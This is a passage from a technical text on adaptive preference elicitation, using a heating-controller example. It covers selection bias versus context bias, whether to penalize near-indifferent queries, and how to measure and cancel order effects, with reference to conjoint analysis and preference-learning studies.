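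Random reversals do less damage than one might expect from their number. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models performed as well as before until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. The heating example shows why this is possible. If a fault reverses 30% of the answers at random, the user still appears to accept five hours at 10 euros half the time, so the learned value stays at 2 euros. Each close call carries only 16% as much information, so the controller needs about six times as many answers, which a large data set can provide. However, standard checks may not reveal the reversals. In Wu's experiment, reversing 30% of labels at random lowered accuracy on the test pairs by only 4.5 points.

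Reversing every answer to a close pair differs from a mild context push. In the logistic choice model, it has the same effect as a push of twice the gap towards the worse policy, whichever policy that is. At a gap of 50 cents, the push is one euro. At a gap of zero, reversal changes nothing on average because both answers are equally likely. Being listed first, by contrast, favours the warmer policy at every gap, so the answers it changes all raise the learned value of an hour.

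## Separating context bias from selection bias

An adaptive learner can arrive at the wrong weights even when only the options' value and random noise influence the user's answers. It uses earlier, noisy answers to choose later questions, and the error that arises from this dependence is called selection bias. So if a controller learns that an hour is worth 2.08 euros when it is worth 2, the designer can't conclude that order or wording caused the difference. If selection caused it, changing the layout will not help.

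### Near-equal questions on a rating scale

Market researchers encountered this problem early. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) examined Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a commercial program that estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product. Respondents first state how important each feature is. The program then shows them pairs of products with nearly equal estimated utility, and they rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. After each rating, the program updates its estimates and picks the next pair.

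The smallest case that produces the bias has two features and two questions. Suppose a warm morning is worth 3 euros to a heating user and a warm evening is worth 2 euros. The user answers each question in euros, with a random error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1 euro. The most balanced first question asks how much more the morning is worth than the evening, and the answer is 1 + e, where e is the error. The most balanced second question asks how much the feature that now looks less valuable is worth on its own.

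In 84% of cases e is above −1, so the evening looks less valuable. The controller measures it directly with the second question and adds the first answer to get the value of the morning. Because these cases exclude the lowest errors, e averages +0.29, and the morning's value comes out 29 cents too high on average. In the other 16%, the morning looks less valuable, so the controller measures it directly and subtracts the first answer to get the value of the evening. Here e averages −1.53, so the evening's value comes out 1.53 euros too high on average.

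Over all cases, both values are 24 cents too high on average. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, and a true difference d between the two weights, the bias in each weight is:

bias = 0.40 × s × exp(−d²/(2s²))

The same 24 cents is 8% of the morning's value and 12% of the evening's. Hauser and Toubia prove for this model that selection biases both weights upward, and the smaller one proportionally more. If the controller's second question were always about the evening, whatever the first answer, e would average zero and neither value would be biased.

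### The winner's curse

For larger problems, Hauser and Toubia argue by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, since they have no general proof. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the winner has usually overestimated its value. Similarly, a learner that picks the pair with the smallest predicted gap tends to pick one whose gap it has underestimated.

Suppose two candidate pairs both have a true gap of 3 euros, and the learner's estimates of these gaps have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 euro. Neither estimate is biased, but the smaller of the two averages 2.44 euros. The user's rating will therefore exceed the prediction by 56 cents on average, and the learner will revise its weights to fit the larger gap. If the better product has more features than the other, the revision tends to raise the weights overall. If it has fewer,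 the revision tends to lower them, but in the simulations these decreases didn't cancel the increases. (The pair is also less of a close call for the user than the learner believes.)

Hauser and Toubia tested this explanation on 1,000 simulated respondents, each of whom stated the importance of ten features and then rated ten pairs. The true weights ranged from 0 to 100. The table gives the results of three of their four tests, next to the bias from ordinary ACA questions.

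| Questions and answers | Average bias in the weights |
|---|---|
| Near-equal pairs, original answers | 4.21 |
| Pairs drawn at random from the same candidates | 0.11 |
| Only pairs with equally many features on each side | −0.25 |
| Near-equal pairs, fresh random errors in the answers | 0.20 |

Only the first figure differs significantly from zero. The last row best separates selection bias from context bias. The simulated respondents had the same weights and faced the same questions, so the choices were exactly as close as before, but the new errors had played no part in selecting the questions, and the bias disappeared.

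In the remaining test, Hauser and Toubia varied the number of questions. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions, then levelled off and declined slightly by the fortieth. They expect it to vanish if a respondent answers all 1,470 possible questions, but no respondent will answer that many.

Selection bias can also point the other way under a different selection rule, so a designer can't recognise it by its sign. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under natural conditions, averages from adaptively collected data are too low. Their example is a clinical trial that tests promising treatments on more patients. A treatment that does badly at first by chance gets few further patients, so there is little new data to correct its low average.

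### The size of the error and the laptop-bag data

Another simulation used weights of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with twenty ratings per respondent. ACA's questions led to estimates of 11.8 for the smallest weight and 111.6 for the largest. Hauser and Toubia put the bias at about 12–18%. The trade-offs would have stayed correct if every weight had risen by the same percentage, but price had one of the small weights, which rose by 18%, so the estimates overstated the importance of money. They implied that the best feature was worth $142 to the simulated buyers, who would have paid $150. A manufacturer who could add that feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

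Balanced questions also reduced efficiency, the precision that a given number of answers provides, by 26.5% compared with a fixed set of questions. The true rating for a perfectly balanced pair is zero and would stay zero if every weight doubled, so such ratings can't reveal the overall size of the weights. Choices differ from ratings because a choice between given options is most informative near indifference.

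Hauser and Toubia then analysed data from real respondents, taken from an experiment described in *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*. The experiment randomly assigned over 300 people to different sets of questions about laptop bags, then gave them $100 to spend on one. Hauser and Toubia compared 80 people who had answered ACA's questions with 88 who had answered a fixed set. Response error, the scatter of the ratings around what a person's estimated weights imply, was 16% higher with ACA's questions (significant at the 0.01 level). This counts against the idea that people answer difficult questions more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the extra scatter came from ordinary noise or from context effects that the model left out.

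The average weights were 42% larger in the ACA group, far more than the 12–18% in the simulation. Selection may have contributed, but so may a context effect. Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991 that respondents try to use the whole rating scale even when the program shows them only nearly equal products, which would also inflate the weights. The groups also consisted of different people, whose tastes may have differed by chance, and their answers contained random error.

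The pattern across features doesn't show whether context bias or selection bias caused the increase. Three of the ten features (size, handle and colour) account for over 90% of the increase, while the logo's weight fell. In the simulation, selection raised all ten weights by 11% to 18%. An experimenter would have to give the ACA group's questions to new respondents to separate the two causes, and this experiment had no such group.

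Pooling everyone's answers to estimate one set of average weights adds a further error, which lowers the estimates. ACA tends to ask about a feature when the respondent seems to value it little, so the answers about it come disproportionately from people with low weights. In a simulation where respondents' tastes varied, the pooled weights were 41% too low. Hauser and Toubia call only this pooling error "selection bias" and use "endogeneity bias" for the effect of earlier noise. The pooling error matters to a designer who estimates each user's weights partly from other users, because such methods pull individual estimates towards a group average that may itself be wrong.

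### What happens when people choose

Preference learners mostly record choices instead of ratings, and Hauser and Toubia found no significant relative bias for choice questions. They simulated 200 people who each answered sixteen questions by choosing one of four products according to logistic choice probabilities. One version adapted the questions to each person's answers, and the other used a fixed set. Errors in small and large weights did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the adaptive questions were 3% more efficient. They conclude that adaptive, utility-balanced choice questions "do not appear to be biased".

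This result limits how far the 12–18% applies to a controller that asks for choices. Hauser and Toubia tested only one adaptive method, which narrows down the set of weights that fit the answers. Controllers that use other methods, such as information gain or uncertainty sampling, could still have selection bias.

Choices can produce selection bias when there are few answers for each unknown. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, study assessments in which examiners compare pairs of essays and the Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Some systems pair essays that seem about equally good. When an examiner compares two strong essays, one must win, and its estimated score rises a lot because it beat a strong opponent. With few comparisons, the scores spread too far apart.

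Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each, in which every choice followed the Bradley-Terry model. All four of their corrected estimation methods worked well with random pairs. With matched pairs, all four made strong items look too strong and weak ones too weak, although one method came close to the true overall spread. They also reanalysed data on 150 English exam essays. The published scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 when an adaptive system chose the pairs and 1.77 when other examiners judged random pairs. With all the data combined, it was 1.52. Different examiners may explain part of the gap between 4.65 and 1.77, but they can't explain the distortion in the simulation.

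A heating controller should have much less of this problem because every answer about heating bears on the same one or two weights, whereas the essays had 150 unknown scores with about 14 judgements on each. And if stretching inflated all the weights in proportion, the controller would still get the trade-off right and would only overestimate how precise the user's answers are.

### When an analysis can ignore selection

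Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply to this kind of result with the likelihood principle. It holds that all the information the data contain about the weights is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the record under each candidate set of weights. They argue that an analysis based on the likelihood can ignore how the questions were chosen.

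For example, the controller offers five hours for 10 euros, the user accepts, and it then offers them for 11 euros, which the user refuses. For a candidate value w, the probability of this record is:

P(accept at 10, given w) × P(offer 11 after an acceptance) × P(refuse at 11, given w)

The middle factor doesn't contain w, because the controller sets the price using only the user's answers, not their weights. The factor is therefore the same for every candidate w and cancels in Bayes' rule. A questionnaire with both prices fixed in advance would lead to the same posterior.

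Liu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Hauser and Toubia's. Hauser and Toubia hold the weights fixed and average the estimates over many possible sets of errors, while Liu and colleagues take the answers as given and ask which weights are plausible. If users' values are distributed as the controller's prior assumes, the posterior matches the actual proportions of weights among all users who give the same series of answers, however the controller chose its questions. But for users who share one particular set of weights, the estimate can still be wrong on average. Hamilton and Tawn reach both conclusions for essays. They find that the same comparisons give the same scores under either method of pairing, but that adaptive pairing more often produces the comparisons that lead to extreme scores.

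*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to choices and shows that the selection factor cancels only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the questions. Even then, the estimates can be biased in small samples, though they are consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as data accumulate.

One study simulated 10,000 people choosing among monthly transport plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system built the rest from each person's earlier choices. The true average value of access to public transport was $100 a month. Estimates that used all the menus so far stayed between $94 and $99. Without the two random menus, the estimate was $191 from the first adaptive menu alone, $133 from the first two, $104 from the first six and $100 from the first ten. A designer makes the same mistake by using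 a user's first answers to choose later questions and then discarding those answers as practice.

Danaf and colleagues attribute Hauser and Toubia's bias to omitting from the estimation answers that were used to select the questions. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* explains that this happened in the simulation with weights from 10 to 100, where the stated importances helped to select the questions but did not enter the estimation. But the simulation behind the winner's-curse tests used ACA's own estimation method, which includes the stated importances, and it still produced a bias of 4.21, so the omission can't be the whole explanation.

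The argument also assumes that the model of the answers is correct. If listing the warmer policy first adds a push of 0.4 euros, the factor for choosing the 11-euro offer still cancels. But the other two factors leave out the push, so the posterior converges to 2.08 euros an hour for five-hour offers, as calculated earlier. "Ignorable" describes only the selection of questions. Danaf and colleagues explicitly leave omitted variables and cognitive biases aside.

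When the model is wrong, the choice of questions can matter even in a large sample. In Sloman and colleagues' simulated gambles, adaptive questions generally did more harm the further the learner's model was from the simulated person. In the heating example, if the push fades as the gap grows, a criterion that selects more close calls lets more of the context effect into the weights. The error is still context bias, because without the push, close calls and clear cases would both lead to 2.

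### Telling the two errors apart

Randomizing the order of the options separates order effects from selection bias. ACA already randomizes which product appears on the left, and its selection bias still arises. But wording and decoy effects also remain when the order is randomized, so a designer needs a second test to separate them from selection bias.

That test does with real people what Hauser and Toubia did by redrawing errors. The designer randomly assigns each user either to the adaptive controller or to a list of questions it produced for someone else, shown in the same layout. A new user's noise can't have influenced that list, so selection bias should disappear from the group average, while context bias shared across users should remain. The designer has to compare groups, because two individuals may have different tastes, and should estimate each person's weights separately before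 averaging to avoid the pooling error.

Contrast with earlier prices is easy to mistake for selection bias, because both depend on the questions the controller has already asked. But the contrast effect should also appear in new users who see the same prices in the same order, and shuffling the order for some of them would reveal it.

| Source of error | Randomize the order of the options | Give the same questions to fresh respondents | Ask more questions |
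|---|---|---|---|
| Push from being listed first | Largely cancels | Remains if the layout is the same | Remains, with a narrower interval around the wrong value |
| Push from wording or a decoy | Remains | Remains | Remains, with a narrower interval around the wrong value |
| Contrast with earlier questions | Remains | Remains if the sequence is the same | Depends on the later questions |
| Selection bias | Remains | Disappears on average | Can grow at first, then fades if the answer model is right and the analysis uses every answer |
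| Random noise | Remains | Takes a new value, zero on average | Shrinks with the square root of the number of answers |

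## Deciding whether to penalize near-indifference

A designer who wants to limit the influence of context could penalize queries near indifference, so that the controller asks about five extra hours at 8 or 12 euros instead of 10. Context would then change fewer answers, but each answer would reveal less about the weights.

### What close decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed what an observer can learn from a person's decisions without asking any questions. In their running example, a doctor who knows the probability q that an emergency patient is having a heart attack decides whether to treat the patient for one. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack carries a loss of c, and missing a heart attack carries a loss of 1 − c. (Only the relative size of the losses matters, so they can sum to 1.) The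 expected loss is c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for not treating, so a doctor who minimizes it treats whenever q is at least c. If missing a heart attack is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, c is 0.2 and the doctor treats when the probability is at least 20%.

Each decision therefore shows only whether that patient's probability lies above or below c. A doctor who treats patients at 50% and 99% but not at 1% could have any c between 0.01 and 0.5, and a thousand more patients at those three probabilities would not narrow the range. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, from this many decisions:

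decisions = ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c is the density of cases close to the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a tenth as many patients near the threshold, the observer needs 738. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If every diagnosis is certain, so that q is always 0 or 1, the observer cannot find c from any number of decisions.

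The "uncertain" in their title refers to the facts of a case. The doctor may be quite sure how bad each mistake is and still find the two actions equally good for a patient at 20%. Cases near that point identify c, so the argument also applies to a heating user who knows exactly what each policy offers. If this user never makes mistakes, accepts five hours at 8 euros and refuses them at 12, an hour could be worth anything from 1.60 to 2.40 euros to them, and asking again at the same prices would not narrow this range.

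But the theorem assumes decisions without random noise, and noise makes clear questions more useful. A user with β = 1 who values an hour at 2 euros accepts 88% of the time at 8 euros and 12% of the time at 12 euros. If they valued an hour at 2.10 euros, those rates would be 92% and 18%. With enough answers, a learner that knows β can distinguish the two values even though neither price is a close call. A penalty on close calls therefore slows learning about a noisy user but doesn't prevent it.

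Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some systematic mistakes, such as a doctor looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, the same number of decisions is enough. If not, under a further smoothness condition, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. A context push is harder to detect. A doctor with a c of 0.2 who is pushed to treat from 15% upwards behaves like a doctor with a c of 0.15, so the observer would infer 0.15 from close decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people may find the comparisons in preference queries hard to judge in the abstract, which could bias their answers. Their result supports learning from close decisions, but these are decisions people make in their work, not answers to a questionnaire.

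### What a move away from indifference costs

When β is known, information gain already accounts for people answering close calls unreliably, and it still peaks at indifference. That unreliability is the usual argument for a penalty, but it isn't a sufficient reason for one. There would be a reason if people also became careless when options were close. For example, if β fell below about 0.65 for close calls but stayed at 1 elsewhere, questions with a gap of 2 euros would be more informative than close calls.

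The other argument is that context changes close answers more easily. To weigh this against the loss of information, suppose one controller always offers five hours at 10 euros, while another alternates between 8 and 12 euros, giving gaps of +2 and −2 euros. With β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.105 for the second controller instead of 0.25, so the second controller needs 2.4 times as many answers to estimate the indifference price equally precisely. For a more consistent user with β = 3, it would need about a hundred times as many.

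A constant push of 0.4 euros biases both controllers equally, so moving away from indifference adds noise without reducing the bias. Moving away is even worse if the push grows with the gap.

A push that fades as 0.4 × exp(−|gap|) is only 5 cents at a gap of 2 euros. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is then as follows after n answers:

- at 10 euros: 0.160 + 4/n
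- at 8 and 12 euros: 0.003 + 9.5/n

These are equal at about 35 answers, so the second controller has the lower error only beyond that. The next table gives the root mean squared error in euros and adds a third controller that asks at 9 and 11 euros.

| Answers | Gap of 0, either push | Gaps of ±2, constant push | Gaps of ±1, fading push | Gaps of ±2, fading push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
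| 35 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With the fading push, the smaller move is a much better trade-off. Asking at 9 and 11 euros takes only 27% more answers for the same precision and removes nearly two thirds of the push, so it is worth doing after about 8 answers. Gaps of 2 euros become better than gaps of 1 euro only after about 240 answers.

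Halving the push makes these thresholds four times as high. They also assume that the first controller asks at the true price of indifference. If it uses its own estimate instead, it drifts to about 10.30 euros, where the push is only 30 cents, and the threshold of 35 roughly doubles. But a designer who averages the weights of many users will pass these thresholds quickly, because averaging reduces the noise but not a push that the users share.

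### Query costs and "about equal" answers

Bıyık and colleagues let the designer subtract a penalty from the information gain of each query. The penalty can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot asks the query with the highest net value. They prove that with this objective the robot should stop asking if and only if that value is negative.

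Applying the same penalty to every query doesn't steer the controller away from queries near indifference. When the controller had estimated the value of an hour to within 5 cents, an offer of five hours yielded 0.0113 bits at 10 euros and 0.0089 bits at 9. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per query, the controller would still ask at 10 euros but would stop rather than ask at 9.

A penalty for near-indifference has to depend on the predicted gap. Suppose the controller subtracts a further 0.005 bits from the value of any question with a predicted gap of less than 1 euro. The net value of the offer at 10 euros falls to 0.0063 bits, and the controller asks at 9 euros instead. The same penalty would make little difference early on, when an answer can yield several tenths of a bit. It matters more as the information per answer shrinks, which is also when bias becomes a larger share of the error. The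 penalty should be zero if the push is the same at every gap, so the designer has to know how the push varies with the gap before deciding how many bits to subtract for a given push.

Bıyık and colleagues also extend their model of the user to include an "About Equal" answer for pairs. Suppose the heating controller's user gives this answer whenever the difference they perceive, which is the gap plus random noise, is less than 1 euro in either direction. When the gap is zero, they say "about equal" 46% of the time and choose each policy 27% of the time. With this option available, a response carries on average about 15% more information about the price of indifference than a forced choice, because the user now picks a policy only when they perceive a clear difference.

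Letting users answer "about equal" does not remove a constant push. If the push is worth 0.4 euros in favour of the warmer policy, the user chooses that policy 35% of the time and the cooler one 20% of the time, and a learner that omits the push still estimates that the user is indifferent at a price of 10.40 euros. The extra answer could help more if position only breaks ties, because a user who would otherwise pick the first policy can say that the two are about equal. But users may also give this answer when two policies are hard to compare, and the learner would then treat a difficult trade-off as an even one.

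### Rejecting pairs that people skip

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter for systems that learn from recordings of robots. A labeler watches two clips and either chooses the better one or skips the pair as too similar to compare. The system trains a network to represent each clip as a point, moving the clips of skipped pairs closer together and those of answered pairs further apart. It then estimates which distances tend to produce clear answers and favours new pairs at those distances. From the pairs that pass this filter, it selects those on which several reward models disagree most, so it still favours pairs whose answers are hard to predict.

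In the main tests, a program answered the queries for nine simulated robot tasks. It knew the true reward of each clip and skipped a pair if the difference was below a threshold. CLARIFY did best on all nine tasks with the lower of two thresholds and on eight with the higher one. On the dial-turning task, for example, robots trained with CLARIFY succeeded 78% of the time with the lower threshold, compared with 57% for selection by disagreement alone. Selection by disagreement also often produced near-ties. On four tasks, the program could answer only 13% to 32% of the queries chosen this way, compared with 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's.

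The test's design favours avoiding close calls, because the reward model learned nothing from a skipped pair. A heating user who must choose between two policies does answer close calls, and the learner can use those answers. The program's answers also had no order or wording effects, so the test cannot show whether the filter reduces them.

Mu and colleagues also ran a small test in which they labeled pairs themselves, giving 100 labels in each of three runs for a simulated walking robot. The robot's average score was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement. They stated a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs, and 87% of those preferences matched the true reward. For disagreement's pairs, the figures were 53% and 67%. Their instructions were to judge stability first, then movement, then posture, so their own trade-offs played little part and the test measured how well they could see which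 robot walked better.

When Mu and colleagues used a stricter filter, selecting only the distances most likely to produce clear answers, the robot's success rate fell from 78% to 61% at turning the dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into a target area. They suggest that the selected queries were too similar to one another.

### Making distant pairs unreliable too

People may also find it hard to compare options that have little in common. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this into their model of how users answer. Each user has an ideal point, such as a favourite room temperature, and tends to prefer the option closer to it. If the two options are at distances a and b from the ideal, the chance of choosing the first is:

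P(first) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), where f = (b² − a²) / (σ₀ √(a⁴ + b⁴))

The constant σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Two nearly identical options are usually almost equally far from the ideal, so f is close to zero and the user is unsure. The user is also unsure when both options are far from the ideal on opposite sides, because the denominator is then large. The method, Info-Synth, looks for the most informative pair under this model and constructs it directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. It favours pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

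The midpoint of the pair is still the learner's best estimate of the ideal, where it expects the user to be indifferent. Suppose a thermostat estimates the ideal temperature at 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. By the paper's rough formula for the distance, it should ask about 19 and 21 degrees. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, it should ask about 19.9 and 20.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart. Yet if σ₀ is 0.1, the model predicts that a user whose ideal is 20.1 will almost certainly choose 20.1. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it sets no lower limit on the differences people can perceive. It penalizes similar options while the learner is uncertain but not when the learner has almost finished, which is when close calls are most common.

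Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, who answered 100 queries in each of five trials. Info-Synth estimated the ideal point better than random pairs did. It also did better than an earlier method for constructing queries when σ₀ was 0.1, but the two did about equally well when σ₀ was 0.001. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for their model of the user.

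A second test replayed the choices of three people who had each compared 837 to 1,874 pairs of Reddit post summaries. A version of the method that picks from existing pairs predicted these choices about as well as an exhaustive search for the most informative pair, and took less time. In a third test, a program compared the driving errors of a simulated robot, and Info-Synth found the best settings for the robot's controller. The program's answers followed an ordinary S-shaped rule, which did not make very dissimilar options harder to compare. None of the tests measured whether people answer more reliably when the options are a moderate distance apart.

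### Choosing questions for the final decision

A system that only has to find one good option doesn't need precise weights. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, score a query by the expected utility of its best option. For two options this is the average, over the learner's beliefs, of whichever value is higher. If both have the same expected value m and the gap between them is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the score is:

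score = m + 0.40 × τ

Suppose the controller estimates that two heating policies are worth about 10 euros each, with an uncertainty of 1 euro in the gap between them. qEUBO gives this pair a score of 10.40. It gives 9.60 to a second pair of policies worth about 8 euros each, with an uncertainty of 4 euros in the gap. Comparing the second pair would provide more information about the weights, but qEUBO selects the first because the final choice is more likely to come from it.

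Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEUBO is the best criterion for choosing a single remaining question if answers contain no errors. If answers are noisy, it falls short of the best by at most a fixed amount. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from the final recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions, whereas under a popular alternative criterion the loss may not converge to zero. They report that qEUBO outperformed the leading earlier criteria in many settings.

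The criterion does not penalize comparisons between nearly equal options. As learning proceeds, the best candidates tend to be close in value, so the criterion will often select comparisons between them. Choosing the wrong one then does little harm, unless the designer later applies the same weights to larger decisions.

### Indistinguishable options and balanced trade-offs

For the heating user, paying 10 cents for three extra minutes of heating and paying 20 euros for ten extra hours both have a utility gap of zero. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between the first pair of options. In the second pair, the differences are obvious and the user has to weigh comfort against money. The changes to the criterion treat these two kinds of close choice differently.

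| Change | Three minutes for 10 cents | Ten hours for 20 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost for every query | Avoided, since it yields almost no information | Still asked |
| Extra cost for small predicted gaps | Avoided | Avoided |
| "About equal" answer | User can decline to choose | User can decline to choose |
| CLARIFY | Avoided if users skip such pairs | Avoided only if users skip these too |
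| Info-Synth | Avoided while the learner is very uncertain | Still asked, unless the options are too dissimilar |
| qEUBO | Asked only if both policies are among the best | Asked only if both policies are among the best |

CLARIFY's result depends on who skips the pairs. The program in its main tests used only the difference in total reward, so it would have skipped both pairs, whereas a person who skips clips because they look alike would skip only the first.

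Avoiding indistinguishable options loses almost no information. When β is known, the three-minute offer provides one forty-thousandth as much information as the ten-hour offer. Context also distorts it far more. If being listed first were worth 40 cents in both cases, three-minute offers would lead the controller to value an hour at 10 euros, while ten-hour offers would lead it to 2.04 euros.

Avoiding the ten-hour trade-off loses more information, since no other question in the example reveals as much about the value of an hour. The main reason to avoid it comes from Shubatt and Yang's model of comparison, in which larger trade-offs are harder to judge. If that difficulty lowers answer precision or increases the push, a medium-sized offer may be better than either extreme. A limit on trade-off size would address this directly, unlike a penalty on small gaps.

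### Random selection as a check

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection is worth using when training language models. A model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a judge picked the better response in each selected pair. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. One version selected pairs at random. The active version first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain what to write, then chose the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The judges were reward models and language models from the GPT-5 family, not people.

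Oh and colleagues mainly measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before this training. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with GPT-5 judges. In one of those six, with the full GPT-5 as judge, the trained model won 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection took 181 seconds per round of queries and training, about 20 times as long as random selection.

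Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help stabilize fragile models. When they used one of the judges to train the small model Gemma-2B to avoid harmful responses, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but did not fall with active selection. Each average covers only three runs, and the large spread between them suggests that only some runs collapsed. The pattern reversed when they used another judge to train Llama-3.2-3B to follow instructions. Accuracy then fell by an average of 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection.

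The active method chose pairs with large predicted differences, so these results do not show that near-indifferent pairs do harm. If anything, they count against penalizing such pairs, since choosing clear pairs did not reliably beat choosing at random. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. In that setting, the benefits of active selection did not justify the extra effort, or the added risk of selection bias. But a heating controller that can ask only fifteen questions may gain much more from choosing them well.

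### A rule for the designer

The first step is to exclude pairs of options that users can't tell apart. Information gain already ranks such pairs low if the controller has larger trade-offs to offer. Uncertainty sampling does not, so it needs an explicit minimum trade-off size. The designer should base this minimum on what people can perceive, because a response model such as the one in Info-Synth may keep shrinking the differences.

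When users can tell the options apart, the default should be not to penalize small gaps. A constant push from context is enough to explain Farmer and colleagues' results with lotteries, and if the push is constant, the penalty only adds noise. Larger trade-offs are then the better remedy, as long as the push and the precision of the answers stay about the same as the trade-offs grow.

A penalty is justified if measurements show that the push fades with the gap and the controller will collect enough answers. For a fixed number of hours, the break-even point is:

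answers needed = (1/(p(1 − p)) − 4) / (β² × (b₀² − b₁²))

Here b₀ is the push at indifference, b₁ is the push at the proposed gap, and p is the predicted chance of acceptance at that gap. If b₁ is at least as large as b₀, no number of answers makes the move worthwhile. The designer should start with a modest move, to prices that the user accepts about 73% and 27% of the time (9 and 11 euros for the heating user), and ask about each price equally often. A thermostat that asks one question a day would reach the break-even point of 8 answers in its second week.

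If the weights will serve only one decision, the controller can stop asking questions once no plausible value of the weights would change that decision. For example, deciding whether to buy five hours for 7 euros depends only on whether an hour is worth more than 1.40 euros to the user, so the controller may never have to ask the user to choose between nearly equal options.

Before accepting the risks of an adaptive system, the designer should also compare it with random questions drawn from the same range of offers, using the same number of answers for each. If answers to the adaptive questions don't predict users' later choices better, the random questions are preferable because they are easier to generate and avoid selection bias.

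## Measuring, cancelling and modelling context effects

A designer needs to measure how the context effect varies with the gap in preference between the options to decide whether to penalize close calls. The designer should also measure the effect before trying to remove it, because correcting for the order of the options does nothing about wording, and some corrections need many extra answers.

### Repeating close calls in reverse order

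The simplest test is to present the same nearly equal choice in both orders. If being listed first is worth 0.4 euros to either policy, heating users choose the warmer policy about 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 97 answers per order to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A thermostat that asks one question a day would take more than six months to collect enough answers from one user, and every question would have to be one where the user is indifferent, so the designer usually has to pool answers from many users.

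Dividing the difference in log-odds between the two orders by 2β gives the push in euros. With 97 answers per order, a 95% interval around 0.4 would run from about 0.11 to 0.69 euros, so the test can show that a push exists but gives only a rough estimate of its size. Detecting a smaller push, like the 5.1% lean that *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports for human annotators, would take about 1,500 answers per order. Testing whether the push fades also takes many answers, because the designer has to repeat the test at a second gap. If the push fell from 40 cents at indifference to 5 cents at a gap of 2 euros, detecting the drop would take about 440 answers per order at each gap, or some 1,750 in all. A designer with a handful of users therefore can't establish that a penalty on close calls would help them.

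How the test is scored also matters. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a version for human annotators, with 15 pairs of texts and the same 15 in reverse order, and calculates the share of biased pairs for each annotator. Counting a pair as biased whenever someone picks the same position twice would be a mistake. At a gap of zero, a heating user with no order effect does so half the time, and a push of 0.4 euros raises that only to 52%. The push mainly changes which position the user picks twice. With the push, it is the first position in 36% of pairs and the second in 16%.

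People also change their answers when the question is the same. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published political science studies in which respondents chose between two profiles, such as two candidates. When respondents faced an identical comparison moments later, they picked the same profile only about 75% of the time. If each answer departs from the person's preference independently and equally often, about 15% of answers are errors. A designer who reverses some pairs should therefore repeat others unchanged, to measure how much inconsistency is unrelated to order. Users may also remember their first answer and stick to it, which would hide an order effect. Showing each order to different users avoids this.

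Pooling can also hide an effect. In August 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began to list answers with tied scores in random instead of chronological order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) uses this change as a natural experiment and reports that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently combined all the pages, had found no significant effect.

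A null result from near-ties also requires careful interpretation. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) reports that when students used pairwise questions to rank projects they had given the same grade, they showed no significant tendency to prefer those they had seen earlier (p = 0.39) or later (p = 0.91). But a grade such as "Very Good" is broad, so a student may have clearly preferred one of the two projects, in which case order would have had little effect on the choice.

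### Cancelling an order effect

If the controller picks the order at random for each question, the push helps the warmer policy half the time and the cooler policy the other half. The user's answers then follow the average of two curves:

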